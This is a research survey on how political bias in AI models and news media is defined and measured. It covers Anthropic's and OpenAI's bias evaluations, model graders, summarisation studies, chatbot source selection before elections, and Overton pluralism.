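A real dispute over Twitter suspensions is similar. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Donald Trump and half Joe Biden. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. This is a large violation of demographic parity, and conservatives had long cited unequal enforcement as evidence of bias. However, the Trump group had also shared four times more links to low-quality news sites.

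That comparison depends on who decides which sites are low quality. The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. The gap appeared with both sets of ratings. They found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

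The study shows that unequal suspensions don't prove bias on their own, because a neutral policy would also have produced them if the two groups behaved differently. It doesn't show that Twitter's policy was neutral, nor do the researchers claim that it does. A test for equalised odds would require knowing which accounts had broken Twitter's rules, then comparing the two groups' suspension rates separately among rule-breakers and among everyone else. Links to untrustworthy sites are only a rough substitute for that information.

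*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes instead of expert ratings. Community Notes is a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users propose corrections to misleading posts. An algorithm rates a note as helpful only if users who normally disagree with each other approve of it. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted proposed notes. They wrote 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats, although Democrats posted more on X overall.

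The imbalance grew under the requirement for agreement across the divide, which should have reduced it if partisan note-writers were the cause. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the researchers had to infer each author's party. Their two methods based on users' social connections, each used alone, gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Users also choose which posts to write notes about, so the data do not measure what share of each party's false posts goes unnoticed.

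### Political training and unequal errors

The text a filter learned from can also make its error rates unequal. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. The researchers gave four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model that predates chatbots, extra training, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained every copy the same way to detect misinformation and hate speech.

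The copies had similar overall accuracy in detecting misinformation, between 86.0% and 88.6%, compared with 88.8% for the original model, but they made different mistakes. Those trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning ones such as CNN, while those trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, both right-trained copies accepted a false claim by Trump that crime was at a record level, and both left-trained copies accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan.

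The results for hate speech were less consistent. Left-trained copies were a point or two better at recognising hate speech against black people, and right-trained copies were usually slightly better when the targets were white. But the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit forums was the worst of the four at recognising hate speech against men.

Developers now often use a general-purpose model with written instructions for this kind of work, and instructions seem to have a weaker effect than the extra training did. Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to adopt political roles and then had them classify hate speech. The assigned role had a modest effect compared with the effects of model size and the group targeted. The experiment tested only assigned roles, so it doesn't show how much a model's default lean affects its classifications.

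### Political orientation as a ground of discrimination

These comparisons between parties assume that treating people differently because of their politics is wrong in something like the way racial discrimination is. Peters (2022) argues for this assumption in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He imagines a university that uses an algorithm to award scholarships. In its past data, liberal students had lower achievement, perhaps because of structural disadvantages, so the algorithm ranks liberal applicants below conservatives with identical grades. If the rejected group were women, people would call the result unfair, and Peters sees no reason to judge it differently when the group is liberals. The same argument would also apply to conservatives seeking jobs in Silicon Valley, where few employees share their politics.

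Peters also thinks that political bias is more likely than racial or gender bias to enter a system unnoticed, because social norms against it are weaker. He cites an experiment by Iyengar and Westwood in which Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most participants preferred the student from their own party, even when the other had better grades, and party affected their decisions more than race did. People with such preferences may introduce them into training data when they label it, and their colleagues are less likely to check for political bias than for racial or gender bias. People also can't always protect themselves by keeping their politics private. In one study Peters describes, an algorithm comparing photographs of a liberal and a conservative correctly told them apart 72% of the time, while human judges did so 55% of the time.

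One objection is that people choose their politics but not their race or sex. Peters replies that political orientation is partly biological, and that race and gender may sometimes involve choice. A better reply is that people can also convert or lose their faith, yet few would accept an employer who rejected applicants for being Catholic. The rejection is wrong because religion has nothing to do with the job, and the same is true of most people's politics.

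Peters acknowledges that the analogy with race has limits. Some hostility between political opponents is normal in a democracy and may even be useful, since it can encourage people to take part in politics. Most people think it acceptable to shun supporters of some extreme views, but they disagree about where to draw the line, and the law differs between countries. Peters therefore confines the argument to decisions in which politics should be irrelevant. It would apply to a chatbot that gave worse tax advice to users it took to be Republicans. It applies less easily when a user asks for an essay in favour of tax cuts, because the request is itself political.

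### From people to viewpoints

Unequal treatment of a viewpoint harms the people who hold it, rather than the viewpoint itself, because they can receive worse service. If a chatbot writes a persuasive speech for a student who supports gun control and a weak one for a student who opposes it, the second student has reason to complain, even if the chatbot has no information about either of them. An auditor who wants to measure this unfairness lacks several things that definitions of fairness between people assume are available.

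Testing for equal treatment requires an agreed list of groups. Tests designed in the United States usually compare left with right, which makes less sense in a country with six or seven significant parties. *Polistemics* scored models separately for each German party, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served parties averaged 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. A comparison of left with right could hide much of that gap, because the low scores for Die Linke would be averaged with those for other left-wing parties. It would also have no obvious place for BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. Including more groups makes equal treatment harder to achieve, but a test can't detect whether a model treats a group badly if it leaves that group out.

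An essay on abortion also has no correct label. Equalised odds and predictive parity both depend on such a label, Y, which records facts such as whether a post was false or a defendant reoffended. An auditor can still use the idea behind counterfactual fairness by changing only the side named in a request and comparing the answers. Without Y, however, this comparison has the same weakness as demographic parity. If the evidence for one side is stronger, a model that reports it accurately will treat the two sides differently.

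Changing the side is hard because a political position can have more than one opposite. A researcher who studies racial discrimination in hiring can change only the name on a CV. But the opposite of "argue that the city should abolish its police force" might be an argument for keeping the force as it is or for doubling it. Only the first of these is a moderate position, so the choice affects how hard the opposing essay is to write and how cautious a model is likely to be when writing it.

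People choose their political views for reasons, which can be good or bad. If a chatbot points out a mistake in one side's argument and finds none in the other's, it has treated the arguments unequally, but it may have been right to do so. A person's race gives the chatbot no comparable reason to treat them differently.

One response is to set different standards for different requests. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation that separates factual questions, instructions to argue a position, questions with a false premise or insulting wording, questions about what "should" happen, and open-ended questions. Senior experts wrote rules for neutrality in each category, with examples of answers that pass and fail. The evaluation therefore doesn't require a chatbot to present both sides when a user has told it to argue for one. So far, it covers only the American left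 and right.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Its stated aim is for Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. The paired-prompt test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and direct requests for the model's opinion.

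Another model grades the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines to help.

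Four of the six models Anthropic tested scored almost the same for even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 35%, Grok 4 with 34% and Llama 4 with 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost never for Grok 4.

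Small differences in this ranking mean little, partly because the models ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt included instructions to behave in the even-handed way that the test rewards, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably affect results. Llama 4 scored too far below the others for its result to be dismissed on those grounds, especially as Gemini came first without a system prompt.

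Newer models have since replaced all six. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes the model's responses to prompts about "bias and integrity" as similar to those of its previous models. That category is broader than political even-handedness, so the statement is not a new score on the paired-prompt test.

A test can satisfy its own definition of equality and still leave out a lot. Anthropic notes that its paired requests deal mainly with American politics, that each conversation consists of one short request and one answer, and that minor topics count as much as major ones. The company also had to decide how similar two answers must be. Almost every model would have failed a test that required the word "although" to appear at the same point in both answers, while a test of length alone would have missed differences in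 persuasiveness.

### A model as the grader

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade all the answers, including Claude's own. To check the results, it had two other models grade a sample. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet about whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The overall even-handedness scores that Sonnet and GPT-5 gave the models were also similar, with a correlation of 0.86.

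These figures are less reassuring than they look, because graders will often agree by chance when most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy. Two models that have learned to treat the same political vocabulary as neutral will agree with each other and both miss the slant. Because of this risk, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses graders with different political tendencies.

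The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one answer only called the issue complex without doing what the user wanted, and others in which one answer was noticeably more persuasive or better organised. Sonnet failed both kinds of pair. Sonnet's judgements fit Anthropic's definition better, but the disagreement shows that two capable models can apply the same instructions differently. It also shows that this matters most for the models that treat the sides least equally.

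Independent researchers have found a larger effect. Amayuelas and colleagues used a similar method to grade 12,318 pairs of passages from their multilingual study, and their main grader rated 14.5% of the pairs unequal. But when they compared graders from three developers, the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results, and nobody has checked these grades against human judgement. The graders all rated models least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, where 60% to 75% of pairs passed.

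When the grader found a pair of passages unequal, it judged the one supporting a policy more helpful 11.5 times as often as the one opposing it. The failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate, where the supporting side is usually the progressive one, so the result looks like a leftward lean. It could also come from a general reluctance to oppose positions, since the models hedged more when opposing one and refused such requests more often. But a general reluctance would not explain the concentration on those three topics, because the 14 topics also included security measures and national identity, which conservatives tend to favour.

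*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticizes the tests run by AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as proprietary and opaque. That criticism is hard to defend for the paired-prompt test, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to use. For *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), other researchers drew on this material to write 3,240 new pairs in the same categories, which they used to train a model to be more even-handed. Anthropic also trains Claude towards the qualities that its test measures. Such training may well improve a model, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model behaves in situations unlike the test.

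### Equal service and unequal opinions

Equal treatment is an incomplete standard because a model can treat both sides equally badly. Amayuelas and colleagues used grading instructions that count a pair as symmetric if the model declines both requests, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would get a perfect score. Similarly, a misinformation filter that never flags anything satisfies equalised odds. Anthropic guards against this by requiring helpful answers and counting refusals separately.

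*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives each answer two scores. The first measures helpfulness and penalises answers that avoid reaching a conclusion. The second places the answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-wing sample answer and a right-wing one, with 3 counting as balanced. The second score brings back the problem of defining the centre, because a more extreme sample answer on one side would move the midpoint.

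A model can also serve both sides equally well and still lean towards one. The Swedish election chatbots tilted towards the Social Democrats by default, but they would do well on a paired-prompt test made up of instructions to argue for a position. Anthropic's test includes questions such as whether the model would support a policy, but its main measure compares the depth and quality of the answers. A model could give supporters of a carbon tax three good reasons for it, and opponents three equally good reasons why they are mistaken. Both answers would favour the tax, even though they matched in length, courtesy and evidence.

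How much this matters depends on what people use a chatbot for. A speechwriter who has chosen a side needs the model to argue that side well, and the paired-prompt test directly measures how well it does so. An undecided person may ask an open question, such as what to think about a carbon tax. That question names no side to swap, so an evaluator has to look for any slant within the one answer.

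## Media bias as slanted selection and framing

Any overview of a policy leaves out most of the available facts. Suppose 20 studies have examined how a higher minimum wage affects employment, and ten found job losses while ten found none. If a chatbot accurately describes four of the studies that found losses and one that didn't, it has said nothing false, but a reader who assumes these five are a representative sample will conclude that about 80% of studies found losses, when only half did. Statisticians would call this sampling bias.

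Order, emphasis and wording can mislead in the same way. A fact-checker who checked each sentence of such an answer would find nothing to correct, because the slant comes from the answer as a whole. This is the best argument for treating media bias as a separate kind of bias. It also makes media bias hard to measure, because a critic has to compare the answer with all the relevant facts the writer could have included, and usually nobody has a full list of them.

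### Gatekeeping, coverage and statements

In *Media Bias in Presidential Elections* (2000), Dave D'Alessio and Mike Allen divided media bias into three types. Gatekeeping bias concerns which stories editors select, coverage bias concerns how much space or airtime each side gets, and statement bias concerns how favourable or hostile the text is. A chatbot could show all three in one answer about an election if it mentioned one candidate's scandal but not the rival's, spent four paragraphs on that candidate and one on the rival, and called that candidate "controversial" and the rival "experienced".

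D'Alessio and Allen pooled 59 studies of US presidential campaigns since 1948. They found no significant bias in newspapers, almost none in news magazines, and small coverage and statement biases in network television news. These are averages for whole industries, so a left-leaning newspaper and a right-leaning one could have cancelled out. A two-candidate race also has an obvious baseline of equal coverage, which most political topics lack. Even that baseline is open to question, because one candidate may do more that is worth reporting.

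Gatekeeping bias is the hardest of the three to measure. If a newspaper runs 30 stories about one party's scandals and ten about the other's, it may be slanted, or the second party may have had fewer scandals. To tell the difference, a researcher would need a list of everything that happened, including events that no outlet reported.

Complaints about chatbots face the same difficulty. In 2026 Fox News reported that conservatives objected when three chatbots, asked for the latest major developments involving the Democratic Senate candidate Graham Platner, largely left out a controversy over his deleted Reddit posts. The president of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, called this the next phase of media bias. The omission is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but to show that it was partisan, a critic would also need a ranked list of the developments the chatbots could have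 mentioned, and the chatbots' answers to the same question about Republicans with comparable controversies.

### Framing

The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article, *Framing*. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what should be done. An article about rising rents might describe landlords' profits and propose rent control. Another might describe the planning rules that limit construction and propose relaxing them. Both could be accurate throughout, but they would lead readers towards different policies.

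In *Framing Bias* (2007), Entman reserved the term "content bias" for consistent patterns of framing that help one side in conflicts over the use of government power. By this definition, a single slanted article isn't content bias, and one lopsided answer isn't enough to establish that a chatbot is biased.

Framing is hard to measure mainly because every text has a frame, so there is no unframed version to compare it with. One solution is to keep the facts fixed and change only who is involved. *Poli-Bias* does this with 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, running each scenario again with the aggressor and the target swapped. Another model then compares the two answers on five features: loaded wording, how serious the harm is made to seem, depth of argument, the legal standards applied, and who is held responsible. It scores each feature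 from 0 for no inconsistency to 3 for a significant one, so a pair can score up to 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also tested fictional countries and pairs of countries with no recent conflict. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about these controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The extra unevenness was mostly in wording and in how the models assigned responsibility. Some of it was unrelated to framing and arose because certain models refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The method gives a clear baseline only for invented events, because real wars never come in pairs that differ only in the names.

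### Comparing news outlets with politicians

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of the missing list by comparing news outlets with politicians. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, counted citations of think tanks and policy groups. They started from the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation, gives members of Congress for their votes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is more liberal. They then recorded which groups the members cited in speeches, and estimated the probability that a citation by a member with score x would go to group j:

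P(j | x) = exp(a_j + b_j·x) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k·x)

The value of a_j reflects how often members cite the group regardless of their politics, and b_j is higher for groups that liberals prefer. The sum in the denominator covers every group. Groseclose and Milyo then treated each news outlet as a member of Congress and found the score x that best explained its citations.

In an example with only two groups, L and C, members who score 50 cite both equally often. If b is 0.04 higher for L than for C, a newspaper that cites L twice as often as C will score about 17.3 points above 50, or about 67, because exp(0.04 × 17.3) ≈ 2. In the real data, 18 of 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter, who scored about 50. The *New York Times* scored about 74 and Fox News's *Special Report* about 40.

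The main objection is that journalists and politicians cite experts for different reasons. A senator cites a group to support a position, while a reporter may just want the best data. If the groups with the best data are also the ones liberals like to quote, the method will classify a careful reporter as a liberal. Politicians' citations can also mislead. The method placed the American Civil Liberties Union near the centre, partly because conservatives had often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill.

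Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used vocabulary instead. They searched the 2005 record of speeches in Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". For each phrase p, they estimated how its frequency f depended on y, a measure of how Republican a member's constituency was:

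f_p = a_p + b_p·y

They then calculated the slant of each newspaper from its own use of the phrases:

slant = Σ b_p (f_p − a_p) / Σ b_p²

With a single phrase, the formula reduces to (f − a) / b, which is the value of y at which a member of Congress would use the phrase as often as the newspaper did. With many phrases, it gives a weighted average of these values, with the most partisan phrases weighted most heavily. Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to more than 400 US newspapers and found that a paper's slant closely followed the politics of its local readers, while who owned it explained little.

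This measures resemblance, but a text can be neutral and still resemble one party's speeches. "Estate tax" is the tax's name in US law, yet using it moves a newspaper's score towards the Democrats. The measure also mixes wording with choice of topic, since a newspaper near the Mexican border will use more immigration vocabulary whatever its politics. Both economic measures place an outlet among politicians, much as a political questionnaire places a model, and in both cases the centre depends on where the politicians stand.

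### Summaries of a known set of articles

When a model summarises articles that a researcher has given it, the pool of material is known. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, collected 742 news articles about 181 events. Every event had at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, according to the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies US news outlets. In one test, they gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles from each category, in random order, and asked for a summary. A classifier trained to recognise political leanings then estimated what share of the output was left, centre or right. If each side's share of the output matched its share of the input, all three figures would be about 33%. The results for the smallest and largest model in each family were:

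| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

The centre's share ranged from 4% to 22% across the 13 models. The right had the largest share in ten models and the left in the other three. These results differ from those of questionnaires, which usually place models on the left.

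But the input figures come from AllSides' ratings of the publishers, while the output figures come from the classifier's labels for the wording of the summaries. If the classifier rarely labelled any text centrist, the centre would seem to disappear even from a proportionate summary. The differences between models are more reliable, because the same classifier labelled all their summaries. It labelled 25% of Gemma 3 27B's output as left-leaning and 54% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's, so at least one of the two models must have departed from the input.

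*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The researchers had nine models write one-line summaries of 1,000 articles, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries' political slant. Most of the mislabelled summaries were labelled centrist. Even when a model was told to write from the right, Gemini often labelled the result centrist. It judged 83% of Grok 4's right-wing summaries to be right-wing, but only 61% of GPT-5's and 53% of its own. Instructions to write from the left usually worked better. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) likewise reports that AI summaries soften the slant of the news.

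The choice of judge could explain much of this disagreement. In a separate test, Kennedy and colleagues asked the same nine models to label 12,000 human-written articles, a third of them from each category. All the commercial models, including Gemini, labelled too many articles as centrist. The best of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini could therefore easily have labelled a summary "centre" that Huang's classifier would have assigned to the right. Until someone runs both judges on the same summaries, neither study settles whether models push the news towards the extremes or the middle.

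Knowing the pool also doesn't settle what a fair summary of it would be. Suppose four left-leaning articles, one centrist article and one right-leaning article cover an event. One of the measures Huang and colleagues used gives the highest score to a summary that devotes a third of its space to each side. Another favors a summary that keeps the proportions of the input, with two-thirds for the left. They found that models did well on one measure by doing worse on the other. In their data, the choice of measure most affects whether a summary counts as fair when an event is heavily covered, because the extra articles about such events came mostly from left-leaning publishers.

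Instructions to be fair led all three model families to write summaries that mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the source articles. The instructions also did little to preserve how favourably the articles portrayed the people they mentioned most. A developer who used such a prompt to reduce statement bias could therefore make gatekeeping bias worse.

### OpenAI's five axes

Most chatbot answers don't start from a set of articles, so a developer has to judge slant from the answer itself. OpenAI's evaluation *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, does this with about 500 prompts on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks why the country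 is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't being used.

GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the answers on five axes:

- User invalidation is dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is repeating and amplifying the political stance of the prompt.
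- Personal political expression is presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage is emphasising one perspective, or omitting others, where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for only one.
- Political refusal is declining to answer a political question without a valid reason.

Asymmetric coverage is the same as coverage bias, and the first two axes are close to statement bias. OpenAI notes that an answer can be biased in these ways even if every fact in it is correct. The other two axes cover different faults. A model that volunteered a moderate opinion would lose marks for personal expression even if it slanted no facts, and a refusal is a failure to serve the user. The overall score therefore measures more than media bias.

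Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the two GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30% compared with its earlier models. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. The models did well on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and less well on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. That difference may reflect a lean in the models. The liberal prompts could also have been more provocative, as there is no common scale for matching prompts on how provocative they are.

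OpenAI's staff also wrote reference answers as examples of objective replies, and even these did not score zero, so zero is not a realistic baseline. A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, because part of it may reflect the strictness of the grading. OpenAI based the references on its own document about how its models should behave and used them to check the grader. The score therefore measures how far a model departs from OpenAI's idea of objectivity, which people outside the company may not share. For example, the fourth axis applies only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, which avoids false balance but requires someone to decide which disputes qualify.

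OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses on every subject, such as recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. If one response in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate just under 0.01% could mean that nearly a tenth of the political responses were biased.

### The sources a chatbot selects

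OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. The evaluation therefore misses much of the gatekeeping for current events. A model's training ends months before an election, so it has to get recent news from web pages, and it can describe a one-sided set of pages in neutral language.

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the US midterms, recording more than 15,750 answers. They followed the process by which a model decides what to search for, receives a list of pages, and chooses which ones to cite. Each step is a kind of editorial decision, and unlike an editor's decisions, it leaves a record.

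The models searched for different information and cited different sources. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and rarely for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. The news outlet cited most was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources, even when answering the same question on the same day. Few of these differences are partisan in themselves, but they affect what voters learn. Claude's readers would learn more about who was winning, and GPT's readers would learn more about what the candidates proposed.

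The search engine can add a slant before the model makes any choice. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google did. Unexpectedly, right-leaning queries brought up more left-leaning content. The paper suggests that search engines may be trying to counteract the slant of a query. Another possible reason is that outlets write a lot about the politicians they oppose, so a hostile question about a politician may lead to outlets on the other side.

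Studies that count the news outlets language models cite usually find few right-leaning ones. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets. If the baseline is an equal share for left and right, this is a large leftward bias.

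However, the most-cited outlets were also overwhelmingly of high quality, and a system that selects for quality will reproduce any political imbalance among such outlets. To separate selection for quality from selection for political slant, a researcher would have to sort the pages the system could have cited by quality, then compare them with the pages it did cite. The quality ratings would also be disputed, because partisans disagree about which outlets are reliable.

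Campaigners have begun to write pages for chatbots to find. In *The Washington Post*'s tests before the midterms, ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes these figures and says that one man runs the site, which he built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about the election. Claude at first tended to link to nonprofits' established voter guides, but by the *Post*'s second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief.

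On the same day, NPR reported a similar problem favoring Democrats. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin that imitate local newspapers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, around half of those that NPR tested. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 articles are all about McCann.

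ChatGPT's claim about the plan may even have accurately described the pages it had found. The slant came from the decision to publish 16 articles about one candidate and none about anyone else. Republican groups use the same technique. *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (Legum, 2026) describes a site called the *Alaska Navigator*, which presents itself as independent news, though the report doesn't cover whether chatbots cite it. ChatGPT relied on both a right-wing site and a Democratic network in the same election, which a fixed political lean would not explain. A better explanation is that few other pages answered those questions, so anyone who wrote one could supply the answer.

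A broader test gave worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so we can't tell from it how many answers were slanted.

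### Covering the range of viewpoints

An evaluator can also look for slant by listing the viewpoints on a question and checking which ones an answer includes. *The Washington Post* examined the arguments that chatbots gave on controversial subjects. According to Hindi's (2026) summary in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. This type of test still requires someone to decide what the sides are and which arguments belong to each.

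Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, take the list of viewpoints from the public instead. The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable, and an answer is Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them. For each question, the researchers sort survey participants into groups with similar opinions. The participants then rate how well a model's answer represents their own view, and a viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it feel represented on average. The score is

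coverage = viewpoints covered / all distinct viewpoints

If people fall into five groups on gun control and an answer satisfies two of them, the answer scores 0.4. In a study of about 1,200 Americans and eight models, average scores were roughly between 0.33 and 0.4, so a typical answer left out most viewpoints.

Overton pluralism requires each answer to cover the range of viewpoints, whereas a model can achieve representativeness while giving every user a one-sided answer. The basic score also weights viewpoints equally, whether a tenth or half of the public holds them, so a model can't score well by satisfying only the majority.

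Measures of media bias usually lack a list of what could have been included. Coverage of viewpoints supplies one for opinions but not for facts, so an answer could include every viewpoint and support only one of them with evidence. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide opinion, because splitting one group into three changes the number of viewpoints an answer is scored against. And because the score doesn't account for evidence, a view based on a factual mistake counts as much as any other if enough people hold it to form a group.

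### Changing the definition or the judge

In many of these tests, a person or a model reads a text and decides whether it is slanted, so the instructions could affect the verdict. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested this with 300 news articles and 354 Americans, each of whom rated six articles on a scale from 1 to 6. They used three definitions for each of four categories of bias, including political and linguistic bias, and gave each participant one randomly chosen definition per category. Four language models then rated every article under every definition.

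People's ratings of linguistic bias clearly depended on the definition they were given. The ratings averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Adding more explanation and examples to a definition had little effect. So two research teams can both say they are measuring linguistic bias and get different results from the same articles.

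Ratings of political bias were more stable. The three definitions of political bias were based on slant, coverage and framing, which are close to the distinctions in the academic literature, but switching between them changed the average rating by at most 0.19 points. People who used the same definition also agreed much more about political bias than about linguistic bias (0.56 versus 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Wessel and colleagues suggest that people form a general idea of bias and apply it whatever the exact wording of the definition. If so, the academic distinctions matter less to ordinary readers than to researchers.

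The models followed the wording more literally than people did. Switching definitions of political bias moved the models' average ratings by 0.37 to 0.76 points, two to four times the shift in people's ratings, while the confidence the models reported hardly changed. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated closely with each other (0.73 to 0.82) but less with people's ratings (0.26 to 0.51). Agreement between model graders is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them. The definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, while obviously partisan articles usually got high ratings under any of the definitions.

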